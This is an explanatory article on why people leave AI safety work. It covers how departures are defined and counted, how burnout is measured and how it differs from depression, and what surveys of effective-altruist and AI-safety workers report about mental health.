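# Burnout and attrition from AI safety work: causes and evidence

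## What counts as leaving AI safety work

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including humanity losing control of AI systems. Probably a few thousand people do this work for a living. People leave because they burn out, stop believing that the research helps, run out of funding, fall out with the community around the field, or find a job they like better. "Leaving AI safety" can refer to any of these departures, and estimates of how many people leave depend heavily on which ones are counted.

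### The workforce

AI safety work is paid or funded research, policy or support work intended to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some technical researchers do interpretability, which means trying to work out what happens inside a model. Others test models for dangerous abilities or develop training methods intended to keep a model honest and under human control. Policy staff draft rules, brief officials and write AI companies' internal procedures. Support staff run training programs, manage research teams, hand out grants and do the accounts.

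The best-known employers in AI safety are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many other people in the field work at nonprofits, university research groups, a few startups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some researchers have no employer and live on grants, usually for a fixed term.

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of the number of safety staff at AI labs. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives the count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the count has no clear definition of safety work. This matters for attrition because a lab could enlarge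 or shrink its safety staff on paper by renaming a team.

The labs pay their own safety staff, but most of the money for safety work elsewhere comes from a handful of philanthropic funders. Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable grants, keeps a table of how much each funder gives to AI safety. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million in 2025, around 70% of the total listed for that year, and Manifund expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026. The table also shows Longview Philanthropy's giving rising from $60 million to $200 million and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. Some of this money is counted twice because funders also give through one another, but not enough to change the overall pattern. Because so much of the money comes from one source, a single funder's change of mind can end jobs at several organizations at once.

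Estimates of the field's size have risen fast, partly because people have counted different things. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, put the number working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 400 (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000). About three quarters did technical research. It also gave a much less certain figure of about 800 people in "complementary roles". If those were mostly support jobs, a broad count at the time would have been about 1,200, three times the narrow one.

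A later article from the same career-advice nonprofit, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a figure of 1,100 people from a 2025 analysis. It describes this as a likely undercount, because the analysis covered only organizations that call their work AI safety, and estimates the true number at "a few thousand". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the nonprofit, likewise thinks that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Neither of these larger estimates comes from a census. The attrition rate depends on which estimate is used. If 100 people left in a year, that would be 9% of a workforce of 1,100 but about 3% of one of 3,000.

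*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) shows why a better count is hard to make. Its writer spent several weeks in spring 2026 trying to list every organization in the field for MATS, a large research fellowship. The same names kept appearing in senior positions at three or four organizations, often because a funder had also become an adviser. Contractors, including the writer, were missing altogether. Other organizations were only partly in the field. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, puts an estimated 10–25% of its effort into people working on AI risk and the rest into subjects such as biosecurity and climate. Someone there could stop doing AI safety work without leaving the organization, and a list of employers would not show the change.

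### The communities and the fellowships

Much of the early AI safety workforce came from two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalist community grew up around the online forum LessWrong and an interest in reasoning well, and its members were discussing the dangers of superhuman AI long before there were many jobs in the field. People who entered the field this way may have friends, housemates, colleagues and funders who all belong to the same circle, so breaking with that circle can also affect their careers.

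People have since begun entering the field from a wider range of backgrounds. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* report that most of the entrants observed came from related jobs such as programming, came from the rationalist community, or took an AI safety job as their first job. The notes also mention groups like Impact Academy, which helps established professionals from unrelated careers move into the field. These professionals have fewer community ties to break if they leave, and usually have an earlier career to return to.

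People often enter AI safety work through a fellowship, a funded and mentored placement in research or policy that usually lasts a few months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programs that accept outsiders and pay a stipend, cover costs or charge nothing. Some are for experienced people. The Anthropic Residency, for instance, takes established technical leaders for between six weeks and six months. Most programs recruit once or twice a year and keep applications open only briefly. Larkin notes that by October 2026, many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed. Someone whose placement ends between application rounds can therefore be out of paid work for months without having decided to leave the field.

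### Kinds of leaving

Attrition is the loss of people from AI safety work as a whole, while turnover is departure from one employer, wherever the person goes next. An organization with high turnover may be losing people to other safety organizations, which is a problem for the organization but possibly not for the field.

Stepping back means staying in the field with fewer hours, less responsibility or a less central role. Headcounts don't measure this. If ten full-time researchers drop to half-time, the headcount is still ten, but the field has lost the work of five.

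Displacement is leaving because a job, grant or organization ended. Disaffiliation is when someone stops identifying with a community or taking part in it, whether or not they keep doing the work. Surveys often measure turnover intention, which means saying that one is thinking of leaving. Many more people say this than leave.

These terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a departure. Attrition and turnover depend on where the person goes, displacement on whose decision it was, and disaffiliation on the person's ties to other people. For example, a researcher at a small nonprofit might cut down to three days a week after an exhausting spring and gradually stop going to EA events. In the autumn a funder declines to renew the nonprofit's grant, the nonprofit closes, and the researcher takes a job at a bank. The researcher has stepped back, then disaffiliated, then been displaced,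 and taking the bank job counts as both turnover and attrition. On a questionnaire that allowed only one reason for leaving, the researcher would probably tick "lost funding", which would be true but would leave out the exhaustion, and perhaps also why the researcher did not look for another safety job.

### Hard cases

A safety researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another and continues similar work counts only as turnover. The move may make the news and hurt the first lab, but the field has the same number of people as before.

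It is harder to say whether a researcher who joins a model-training team at a lab has left AI safety work. Most such jobs fall outside AI safety because they are capabilities work, meaning that their main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. The researcher may argue that safety-minded people should be involved when a company trains its models, and some training teams do work on making models behave well. But almost anyone can claim a good motive, so it seems better to go by what the job mainly consists of and count an ordinary model-training job as attrition, though outsiders often cannot tell from a job title what the work involves.

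A fellow whose stipend has run out and who is waiting to hear about a grant would be counted as having left, because AI safety work is by definition paid or funded. But the fellow may return a month later. A fair rule would allow a gap of a stated length, such as six months, before recording a departure. Retention figures reported without such a rule are difficult to compare.

A researcher who becomes a manager has not left AI safety work, because support work is part of the field. The field may have one fewer person doing research directly, but the people the manager supervises may get more done. Someone who leaves the EA or rationalist community but keeps their job has not left AI safety work either, although a survey sent through community mailing lists may no longer reach them.

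These rulings affect the retention rate, which is the share of a defined starting group still in the field after a stated time. For example, a starting group might be 100 people who all hold AI safety jobs or grants on the same day. Two years later, 60 are in the same job and 12 do the same work for another employer. Five have become managers at the same organization, and four have kept their jobs but left the community. Six are waiting for a grant, eight have joined model-training teams, and five work in something unrelated.

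| Who counts as still in AI safety work | Retention after two years |
|---|---|
| People doing the same work as before and still in the community | 72% |
| The same, plus managers | 77% |
| The same, plus people who left the community and kept the job | 81% |
| The same, plus people waiting for a grant | 87% |
| The same, plus people on model-training teams | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic enough to justify caution. For the same 100 people, attrition is 5% on the loosest ruling and 28% on the strictest. The rulings argued for above give a retention rate of 81%, or 87% if everyone waiting for a grant is within the permitted gap. Counting by employer would give a turnover of 31%, because only 69 of the 100 are still where they started.

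### Why people go, and why they say they go

The possible causes of leaving are mostly familiar from other professions. One is exhaustion, including burnout, a response to chronic work stress. Another is disillusionment, when people stop believing that the work is effective, needed or well directed. Funding can also run out. Some people break with the surrounding community, either after a scandal or gradually, and others come into conflict with an employer, for example over how a lab balances caution against speed. Some leave because of family or pay, such as when a partner cannot move to San Francisco or a second child makes a one-year grant seem too risky. Others are a poor fit for their job, which can be hard to fix in a small field without leaving it.

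The reason a person gives for leaving may not be the deciding one. In a field of a few thousand people, anyone leaving is likely to need a reference from someone who knows their former boss, so they have an incentive to cite family reasons and not mention problems with the boss. Public resignations are skewed differently. People write at length about leaving on principle, but few write essays about being tired or wanting a higher salary, so a collection of exit essays will overrepresent principled departures.

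People can also be wrong about their own reasons for leaving. Mental distance from the job is one sign of burnout, and the person experiencing it may find it hard to distinguish from a considered judgment that the work is pointless. Conversely, working for a year on something one no longer believes in is tiring, and that tiredness can be mistaken for burnout. People also tend to blame the last event before a resignation, such as a rejected paper or a bad meeting, for a decision that took months.

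A more useful test is to ask what would have kept the person. If someone blames exhaustion but would have left even after a long holiday, exhaustion was not the deciding cause. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can compare people who left with people who stayed. If 60% of both groups report exhaustion, it may be a serious problem and still explain little about who leaves. Exit accounts alone cannot settle this because they cover only people who left.

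### People who never got in

Some of the people who seem to have left AI safety never had a job in it. They completed a fellowship, applied for jobs for a year, and went back to software or graduate school. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical work, and the interviews suggested that some promising candidates could not find a way into the field. These were impressions, so they don't show how common this is, but the problem they describe is one of hiring and mentoring capacity, and better working conditions for existing staff would do little to help these candidates.

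It makes more sense to treat a fellowship as training than as entry into the field, and to count entry from the first job or grant afterward. This boundary is slightly awkward because a fellowship is itself funded research, so a strict reader could say that every fellow has already entered. Under this rule, a fellow waiting for a first grant has not yet entered, while a researcher waiting for a renewal is at risk of displacement.

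Figures for fellowship alumni usually count from the fellowship rather than from the first job or grant in the field, so they mix people who left AI safety work with people who never entered it. Suppose that 100 people finish a program, 75 find a job or grant in AI safety, and six of those 75 have left two years later. The program can correctly report that 69% of its alumni work in the field. Only 8% of those who entered the field have left, but a reader might conclude that almost a third have, because the 69% figure also reflects the 25 people who never entered.

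## What burnout means and how it is measured

The usual signs of burnout are exhaustion, mental distance from the job and reduced effectiveness. Psychologists have studied burnout for about fifty years and still disagree about what causes it, how to measure it and whether it differs from depression. These disagreements make it hard to interpret a claim that a certain percentage of AI safety researchers are burned out.

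### Origins of the concept

*A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* credits the first two articles on burnout to Herbert Freudenberger in 1974 and Christina Maslach in 1976. Freudenberger, a clinical psychologist at an alternative health care agency, wrote about staff who worked with drug users. *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?* describes this early work as autobiographical and qualitative. Maslach, a social psychologist, interviewed people in human services and noticed that many were emotionally exhausted, cynical about their clients and unsure of their own competence.

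Maslach's three observations became the three dimensions of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire from 1981. The first version measured emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (treating clients as objects) and reduced personal accomplishment. A later version is for any kind of job, so it would suit a researcher with no clients or patients. It measures exhaustion, cynicism about the work and reduced professional efficacy. By one estimate, 88% of publications on burnout use the inventory. *The Hungarian adaptation of the work-related Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* points out that the definition of burnout became tied to what this one questionnaire measured.

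In *Beliefs about burnout* (2024), Bianchi and Schonfeld, two long-standing critics of the concept, object that Maslach settled on a cause and a list of symptoms before anyone had studied burnout systematically. They seem to be right about the 1970s, but an idea that began with anecdotes can still be correct, so the later evidence matters more.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the same three dimensions in ICD-11, the latest edition of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as resulting from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed" and says the term should not be applied to other areas of life. ICD-11 lists burnout in a chapter on reasons people contact health services, and WHO does not classify it as a medical condition. WHO added to the confusion about this in May 2019, when it mistakenly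 announced that it had listed burnout as a disease for the first time. It corrected itself a day later, as Medical Xpress' *'Burn-out' is an 'occupational phenomenon' not disease* (2019) reported. The American Medical Association (AMA) notes that a doctor should first rule out adjustment, anxiety and mood disorders.

### Two questionnaires

Respondents to the Maslach inventory rate how often they have certain feelings about work, on a seven-point scale from never to daily. Each dimension is scored separately, and high exhaustion, high cynicism and low efficacy point towards burnout. According to the manual, users should not combine the three into one burnout score, so the inventory does not sort people into burned out and not burned out.

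Many researchers sorted people by level of burnout using cut-offs from an earlier edition of the Maslach Burnout Inventory manual. Those cut-offs had divided early groups of volunteers into thirds. Someone in the top third for exhaustion was more tired than most of the others, but might have been healthy and working well. The inventory's developers later called the cut-offs a mistake and removed them.

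The Burnout Assessment Tool is a newer questionnaire, designed partly to give a single score. To develop it, Schaufeli, Desart and De Witte interviewed 49 family doctors, psychologists and occupational physicians about patients with burnout (*Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)*, 2020). Maslach had mostly interviewed healthy workers about themselves. The practitioners mentioned 260 symptoms, which the researchers grouped into four core dimensions and some secondary complaints. Two of the core dimensions, exhaustion and mental distance, have counterparts in the older inventory. The other two are cognitive impairment, such as trouble concentrating, and emotional impairment, such as trouble controlling anger. The tool leaves out the older inventory's third dimension, reduced efficacy, because the practitioners saw it as a result of burnout rather than part of it.

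The core part of the tool has 23 questions, answered from never (1) to always (5), and the score is the average of the answers. In a representative sample of 1,500 Flemish employees, the four dimensions correlated closely enough to justify a total score, and the results agreed well with those from the Maslach inventory. The tool's developers ran these tests themselves, and the single score again raised the problem of where to set the cutoff for burnout. Under tentative criteria from 2023, according to Bianchi and Schonfeld, someone who has the symptoms only "sometimes" can count as a clinical case. That would include many people with ordinary work and family demands.

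### Two explanations of how burnout develops

Marta, an invented researcher, left a software company for a six-month AI safety grant. She is testing whether measurements of a language model's internal activity can show when it is lying. She works in a shared office and talks to a mentor every two weeks. Her money runs out when the grant ends, so she has to apply for another grant in month four, preferably with results.

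*Revitalising burnout research* (Demerouti and Bakker, 2025) defends the job demands-resources model, which divides a job into demands and resources. Demands, such as workload and conflicting expectations, take effort. Resources, such as support and useful feedback, help people reach their goals and develop. In this model, demands and resources affect burnout by separate routes.

In the first route, demands lead to exhaustion. Marta's early experiments fail in month two, and she starts working weekends to have results by month four. She no longer recovers between weeks, and her tiredness leads to coding mistakes. She has to rerun experiments, which adds to her work. Demerouti and Bakker cite a weekly diary study that found a similar pattern. In weeks with a high workload, people had more symptoms and undermined their own work more, especially if they were already burned out.

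In the second route, a lack of resources leads to detachment. Marta's mentor cancels two meetings and nobody comments on her draft. She can't tell whether the project is any good, so she begins to care less about it and stops going to a reading group. By month five she is both exhausted and detached, and burnout in the full sense requires both.

In Maslach and Michael Leiter's model, the worse the match between a person and their job in six areas, the greater the expected risk of burnout. *Predictors of new graduate nurses’ health over the first 4 years* briefly defines the six areas.

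| Area | What it covers | Marta's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Whether the demands are manageable | Experiments and a grant application in the same months |
| Control | Autonomy and a say in decisions | Chooses her experiments, but a funder decides whether she has a job |
| Reward | Pay and recognition | Earns less than before, and few people notice the work |
| Community | Relationships with colleagues | Friendly office, but nobody there knows her subject |
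| Fairness | Whether decisions seem just | A friend with weaker results gets funded, and nobody explains why |
| Values | Whether her priorities match the job's | Cares about the question, but is choosing experiments that will publish quickly |

The two models would often lead to the same advice, but they differ more about who is at risk. A twelve-month grant would spare Marta one application and give her some security. A six-month grant is a strain for almost anyone under the demands-resources model, though some people cope better than others, while under the matching model it might suit someone with savings who likes changing projects twice a year.

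Researchers have tested some parts of these models much more than others. The review *Burnout in nursing* found that studies typically supported the six areas as predictors of burnout, but 31 studies considered workload and only nine explicitly examined community, fairness or values. These three areas may matter more than workload in a small field where people know their funders socially.

Researchers also disagree about how much the job contributes to burnout. Bianchi and Schonfeld rely on a 2020 meta-analysis by Guthier and colleagues, which combined 48 longitudinal studies of 26,319 people and found that job stressors had only small effects on burnout. It found stronger evidence that burnout leads to more stressors later. Demerouti and Bakker reply that these analyses control for earlier exhaustion. Exhaustion changes little from year to year, so this year's workload has little change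 left to predict. This explains why a real effect might look small, but it does not show that the effect is large. Only experiments that change people's jobs could show that, and Demerouti and Bakker admit that such studies are very rare. Marta's grant is a plausible cause of her exhaustion, but a breakup or a thyroid disorder could cause much the same exhaustion.

### Burnout and depression

Freudenberger remarked in 1974 that a burned-out person looks, acts and seems depressed. Bianchi and Schonfeld think burnout is probably a set of depressive symptoms. Part of their argument is that a syndrome is a group of symptoms that tend to occur together. If exhaustion occurs more often with depression than with cynicism and inefficacy, it is odd to group it with those two and call the result a separate condition.

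Bianchi, Verkuilen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Burnout a Depressive Condition?*, analysed 14 samples totalling 12,417 people and found that exhaustion correlated more strongly with depressive symptoms than with the other parts of burnout. Its correlation with depression was 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Other researchers get lower figures. Koutsimani, Montgomery and Georganta (2019) combined 69 studies in *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety* and found a correlation of 0.52 between burnout and depression, which they took as evidence that the two are different conditions. Baka, Prusik and Grala (2025), in *Burnout or Depression?*, report that a later meta-analysis by Meier and Kim, covering 46,191 people, found a correlation of 0.55 between exhaustion and depression. Baka and colleagues' own survey of 9,793 Polish police officers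 gave 0.56.

Part of the gap comes from a statistical correction. Measurement error in questionnaires makes correlations look weaker than they are. Bianchi and colleagues corrected for this by, in effect, dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. For two scales with reliabilities of 0.9, which is typical of good ones, an observed correlation of 0.55 becomes about 0.61. The correction alone probably can't explain a figure of 0.80. Who was surveyed may also matter. Koutsimani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 among educational staff and 0.49 among employees in general, and over two fifths of Bianchi and colleagues' participants worked in education.

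A correlation cannot settle whether burnout and depression overlap. *From Burnout to Occupational Depression* cites Meier and Kim's observation that researchers have used the same figure, about 0.50, to argue both that they do and that they don't. The way individual answers group together is more informative. In the Polish survey, answers about depression formed their own group, while those about exhaustion and disengagement from work were almost impossible to tell apart. *Association of Physician Burnout With Suicidal Ideation and Medical Errors* also found that doctors' answers about burnout and depression separated clearly, except on one statement about being at the end of one's rope.

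Perhaps the best recent evidence is from *The burnout-depression conundrum* (De Beer, Hakanen and colleagues, 2025), which studied 5,199 employees in four European countries and 5,791 patients with diagnoses such as burnout and depression. It found a strong element of general distress common to burnout and depression, and equally strong elements specific to each. Two of the researchers, Schaufeli and De Witte, developed the Burnout Assessment Tool, so they had an interest in finding burnout distinct. But Jari Hakanen also worked on the study that reported 0.80.

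Demerouti and Bakker also distinguish burnout from depression on the grounds that burnout concerns work, while depression can affect every part of life and includes symptoms, such as changes in appetite and thoughts of death, that do not define burnout. Bianchi and Schonfeld answer by comparing burnout to back pain, which is still back pain when a job causes it. Maslach and Leiter have suggested that questions about fatigue, which appear on both burnout and depression questionnaires, inflate the correlation between the two, but the correlation barely changed when researchers removed those questions from the depression scales.

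The defenders also disagree among themselves. According to Bianchi and Schonfeld's *Burnout forever* (2025), Schaufeli, De Witte, Demerouti and Bakker want a way to diagnose burnout, while Leiter and Arla Day oppose one. Maslach and Leiter worry that a diagnosis would blame the worker and excuse the workplace. That worry is fair, but nobody can count cases without a diagnosis.

Burnout and depression appear to overlap heavily without being interchangeable. The distinction is least useful in severe cases. *Subtypes in clinical burnout patients enrolled in an employee rehabilitation program* reports that, in one program, 90% of the most burned-out group scored above a cut-off for clinical depression, compared with 41% of those who were mainly exhausted. If someone can hardly get out of bed, calling it burnout could delay treatment for depression.

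### Why estimates of prevalence vary

In a 2018 *JAMA* review of 182 studies of physician burnout, Rotenstein and colleagues found 142 definitions of burnout and questioned whether any figure for its prevalence could be meaningfully interpreted. Bianchi and Schonfeld cite a survey of nearly 7,000 American surgery residents in which between 3% and 91% were burned out, depending on the definition used.

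Pooled burnout rates are still hard to interpret because studies define burnout differently. *Physician burnout in the Eastern Mediterranean region* gives a rate of 24.5% for bad scores on all three Maslach dimensions, 41.6% for bad scores on any two, and 35.6% for a bad score on any one. The rate for any one should be at least as high as the rate for any two, because everyone with two bad scores also has one. But the two rates come from different and quite small sets of studies, so the difference between them reflects who was surveyed as well as how burnout was defined.

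In *New contribution to discussion about burnout*, Schaufeli summarizes the reply he and De Witte wrote to their critics. They distinguish mild burnout complaints, which have become slightly more common, from clinical burnout, whose rate is low and stable. They consider talk of a burnout pandemic overstated, and their critics largely agree. A headline figure of 50% nearly always refers to mild complaints rather than clinical burnout.

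Many surveys have people tick a box if they are burned out, instead of using a validated scale. Respondents then apply their own definitions of burnout. One person may tick the box after a bad month, while another who has been exhausted for a year leaves it blank because they are still getting to work. The answer also doesn't show how severe the problem is, or whether it is exhaustion or cynicism. On a validated scale, all respondents report how often they have the same set of experiences.

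Short measures can still be useful. In the study of doctors, a single burnout question with graded answers, taken from the Mini-Z survey, grouped with the longer exhaustion scales. A yes-or-no box gives less information, and a "burnout" box in a list of reasons for leaving a job gives less still, because respondents must also judge a cause. The best way to compare AI safety researchers with, say, doctoral students would be to give both groups the same scale and report average scores, which require no cut-off.

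### Work as a calling

People in AI safety often believe that their work could help prevent a catastrophe. That belief could make a hard job easier to bear, but it could also make people less willing to stop working at the end of the day. The first burnout researchers studied people with a similar sense of purpose, such as the staff of drug programs, but their choice of subjects doesn't show that a sense of purpose causes burnout.

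In the best-known study of the question, *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who saw the job as a calling identified more strongly with it and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to regard it as a moral duty, to give up pay, comfort and personal time for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. BYU News, from Thompson's university, adds that they were more satisfied with their work.

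The study measured sacrifice, not burnout, so it shows how a calling might lead to overwork but not that it burns people out. The comparison with AI safety is also limited, because many machine-learning researchers could get a well-paid job elsewhere, which gives employers a reason to pay them properly. They are more likely to sacrifice by working long hours than by accepting low pay. The "higher standard" may carry over best, since someone who joined an organization to protect humanity will probably mind more than other employees when it cuts corners.

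A sense of purpose probably reduces some parts of burnout and worsens others. In the demands-resources model, purpose is a resource and should protect against cynicism. But it doesn't reduce working hours, and if it persuades someone to work through Christmas, it adds to their exhaustion. *Burnout and Nursing Care* also describes how highly committed staff are badly disappointed when they cannot finish tasks they consider essential. People in AI safety could face the same disappointment, because their essential task may be one that nobody knows how to finish.

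If this is right, committed researchers could become very exhausted while still sounding enthusiastic, and a manager watching for cynicism would miss them. The protection would also last only as long as they believed in the work, so losing confidence in the research could make the same hours much harder to bear.

### Burnout and disillusionment

Someone can be disillusioned with a project without being burned out. This would be true of Marta if she got her second grant, took a month off and came back sleeping well and enjoying her code, but had concluded that her lie detector would fail on more capable models.

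A burnout questionnaire could easily confuse the two, because the standard definition of burnout includes cynicism about the value of one's occupation. A researcher with good reasons to think a project worthless may therefore get a high cynicism score. The exhaustion score helps to separate them. Demerouti and Bakker describe a 2008 study that sorted employees into four groups: burned out, exhausted, disengaged and none of these. Marta after her holiday would be in the disengaged group. Adding her scores together, or counting a high score on any one dimension as burnout, would hide the fact that she isn't exhausted.

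The content of Marta's doubts can also help distinguish disillusionment from burnout. Disillusioned people usually have reasons for objecting to something specific, so Marta might happily move to another safety project that avoids the flaw she found. The detachment of burnout is more likely to spread to everything at work, including tasks she used to like and ideas she doesn't object to.

Rest is not a very reliable way to tell whether someone's doubts about their research come from burnout. Schaufeli and colleagues cite research in which burnout patients still performed worse than healthy people on cognitive tests after two years. Doubts that persist after a two-week holiday could therefore be a considered judgment or a symptom of burnout that needs longer to heal. To tell these apart, a survey would need to measure exhaustion and ask separately whether respondents think the research will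 work.

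## What mental-health surveys of these communities found

No large published survey appears to have given AI safety workers a burnout scale or separately asked whether they still believe in their research. *Knowing too much alone*, an EA Forum post about distress among people in AI safety and governance, reasons mostly by analogy, and its writer had never seen a study of the subject. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists, many of whom have jobs unrelated to AI. Nearly all of these surveys relied on volunteer respondents, and the organizers were often planning or promoting a mental health service.

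### Greenberg's 2026 survey

The survey closest to the subject is by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who runs Clearer Thinking, a website with psychological tests and self-improvement tools. It covered people working on problems that effective altruists consider especially important. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit. According to the episode summary, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026), they recorded the conversation on 12 and 15 June 2026. The episode came out on the same day as a self-improvement book that Greenberg co-wrote.

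About 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The sample included people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and EA community building, and the published percentages cover all of them together. If half the respondents worked on AI safety, for example, an overall burnout rate of 59% could mean 40% in AI safety and 78% elsewhere, or the reverse.

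Respondents chose the problems they had faced from a list.

| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to work | 28% |
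| Fear of death, for oneself or others | 22% |

Because so few people answered, chance alone could shift the figures near 50% by roughly nine to thirteen percentage points in either direction. The figures for imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety are all within six points of each other, so their order means little.

The median respondent chose six problems, but the percentages don't measure how severe any of them were. Someone who lies awake every night and someone who checks messages on Sundays could both report difficulty switching off. The 59% who reported burnout also used their own definitions of the word, and some of them may have recovered by the time they answered.

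A list also reminds people of problems they would not have mentioned themselves. When Greenberg's team asked respondents to describe their difficulties in their own words, about 9% mentioned fear of death, while 22% had picked it from the list. About 13% mentioned loneliness or trouble with relationships, well below the share who had picked either one. The lower figures probably miss some people who didn't bother to write everything down, but they better reflect what was most on people's minds.

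Two other results bear more directly on attrition. Of those who answered, 52% said these problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of them. The second figure combines cutting back with turnover intention, so it would include both someone who once considered a four-day week and someone applying for other jobs. It also doesn't show how many would have left their field altogether.

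Very few respondents appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez was surprised that so many people had thought about leaving when so few seemed to be clinically ill. Greenberg said that work can be psychologically hard without causing either disorder, which fits the distinction between mild and clinical burnout. Another possible reason is that surveys of people who are currently working tend to miss those too ill to work, whether on leave or no longer employed.

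The questionnaire may also have overstated how hard the work was on people. One question asked how difficult it had been for respondents' mental health, on a scale that started at zero and gave no way to say that the work had helped. A couple of people complained about this. One said that hopelessness had been among their biggest problems and that working on the issues had largely resolved it. Other respondents said that their anxiety went down once they started doing something about the problem. For people like these, leaving AI safety could mean losing something that helped them cope with the danger.

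Rodriguez also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a common progression in which people are often excited at first to have found such important work, then settle into a constant low-grade state of emergency and feel compelled to monitor the news. After some years, this can become a cycle of intense work and exhaustion. One survey respondent described alternating between being "frantic and anxious" and being so burned out that they procrastinated. The therapists had also seen close friends fall out over whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a frontier lab. Therapists only meet people who seek help, so their accounts are more useful for understanding these problems than for estimating how common they are.

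Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family were the most helpful responses, according to respondents who had tried them. These reports may overstate how much therapy helped, because people usually seek it when they feel worst, and some would have improved without it. When asked what they would tell someone like themselves who was about to enter the field, many respondents recommended working at a sustainable pace, keeping friends outside the community, and acting on early signs, such as poor sleep, before burnout sets in.

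### Surveys designed around mental health

The first survey devoted to mental health in EA came out in 2019 and had 303 respondents. Its organizers asked about diagnoses, hours of work missed in the past two weeks and access to treatment. Of the respondents, 45% had been diagnosed with at least one of the listed disorders. Another 26% were undiagnosed but thought they had one, bringing the total to 71%. The published analysis compared this with national rates of mental disorder, which did not exceed about 25% in any country where EA had a presence.

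That comparison exaggerates the difference. National figures of this kind generally count people who have a disorder in a given year, while the survey question covered anyone who had ever received a diagnosis. A person diagnosed with depression at 19 and well at 30 would count in the survey but not in the national rate. The sample also differed from that of a 2018 general survey of effective altruists. Men made up 54% of respondents rather than 67%, and a larger share described their gender as something other than male or female or declined to answer. The analysis concluded that either EA or the survey had attracted people with mental disorders, but that the data could not show which.

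The organizers also looked at whether more involved people had worse mental health, comparing five measures of involvement with four of mental illness. In 17 of the 20 combinations, more involved people were slightly better off, but none of the 20 results was statistically significant. All 20 came from the same 303 people, so together they provide much less evidence than 20 independent results would. Also, if deep involvement had driven some people out of EA, they probably would not have answered the survey.

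The second survey, from 2021, had 352 respondents, and its organizers designed it for people who were struggling. The advertisement did not make this clear at first, so they removed four respondents who said they had no mental health problems. The 322 people who answered the main question could select any problems they wanted support with, and most often chose anxiety (66%), followed by depression (60%) and burnout (49%). These figures are not rates for the whole community, because the organizers had tried to exclude people who were well.

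The survey is more informative about treatment. About 45% of the 346 people who answered disagreed that they were getting the care they needed. Most said that mental healthcare never or rarely caused them financial difficulties, and few were held back much by stigma. Trouble finding useful information was more common. Six people volunteered that they had trouble finding therapists who accepted their values or whom they trusted, and some reported that a therapist had treated their wish to do as much good as possible as a sign of illness. Six is a small number, but a safety researcher might have similar difficulty with a therapist who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary.

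Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group therapy programs for effective altruists, organized a third survey with several partners. Its recruitment post, *The EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2023*, invited people to help identify what was holding back the community's performance and well-being. The results are in Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas (2023), *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*. The percentages imply that about 187 people took part, and their average age was 29. The most common complaint was trouble with concentration, attention and focus (55%), ahead of productivity (36%) and procrastination (34%). These problems could be symptoms of burnout, but they could equally come from attention deficit disorder or a dull task.

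Respondents were more positive about their health overall, with 58% rating their mental health as good or better. Their average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with a European Union average of 7.3 in 2018, and 70% gave a score of 6 to 8. Jennings and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as typical of EA, because they had advertised the survey heavily in groups interested in mental health.

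A larger follow-up, Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026*, may exist only as unpublished data. The survey was open to any adult who engaged with EA, "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". That wording should have attracted a more varied group than the 2021 survey did. Rethink Wellbeing also advertised it on LessWrong, in *EA mental health and wellbeing survey*, so rationalists outside EA may have responded too. The survey closed on 15 March, and Rethink Wellbeing promised results for April or May, but by early December it did not seem to have published them.

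Surveys on other subjects avoid some of these recruitment problems. In 2020, 993 self-described effective altruists completed the reader survey of Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that was popular with rationalists. For each of 13 mental health conditions, readers could report a formal diagnosis or say they suspected they had it. The survey covered many topics, so people with these conditions had no special reason to take part. But a psychiatrist's blog may attract readers with a psychiatric history. A list of diagnoses is also a poor way to detect burnout, which is not officially a medical condition.

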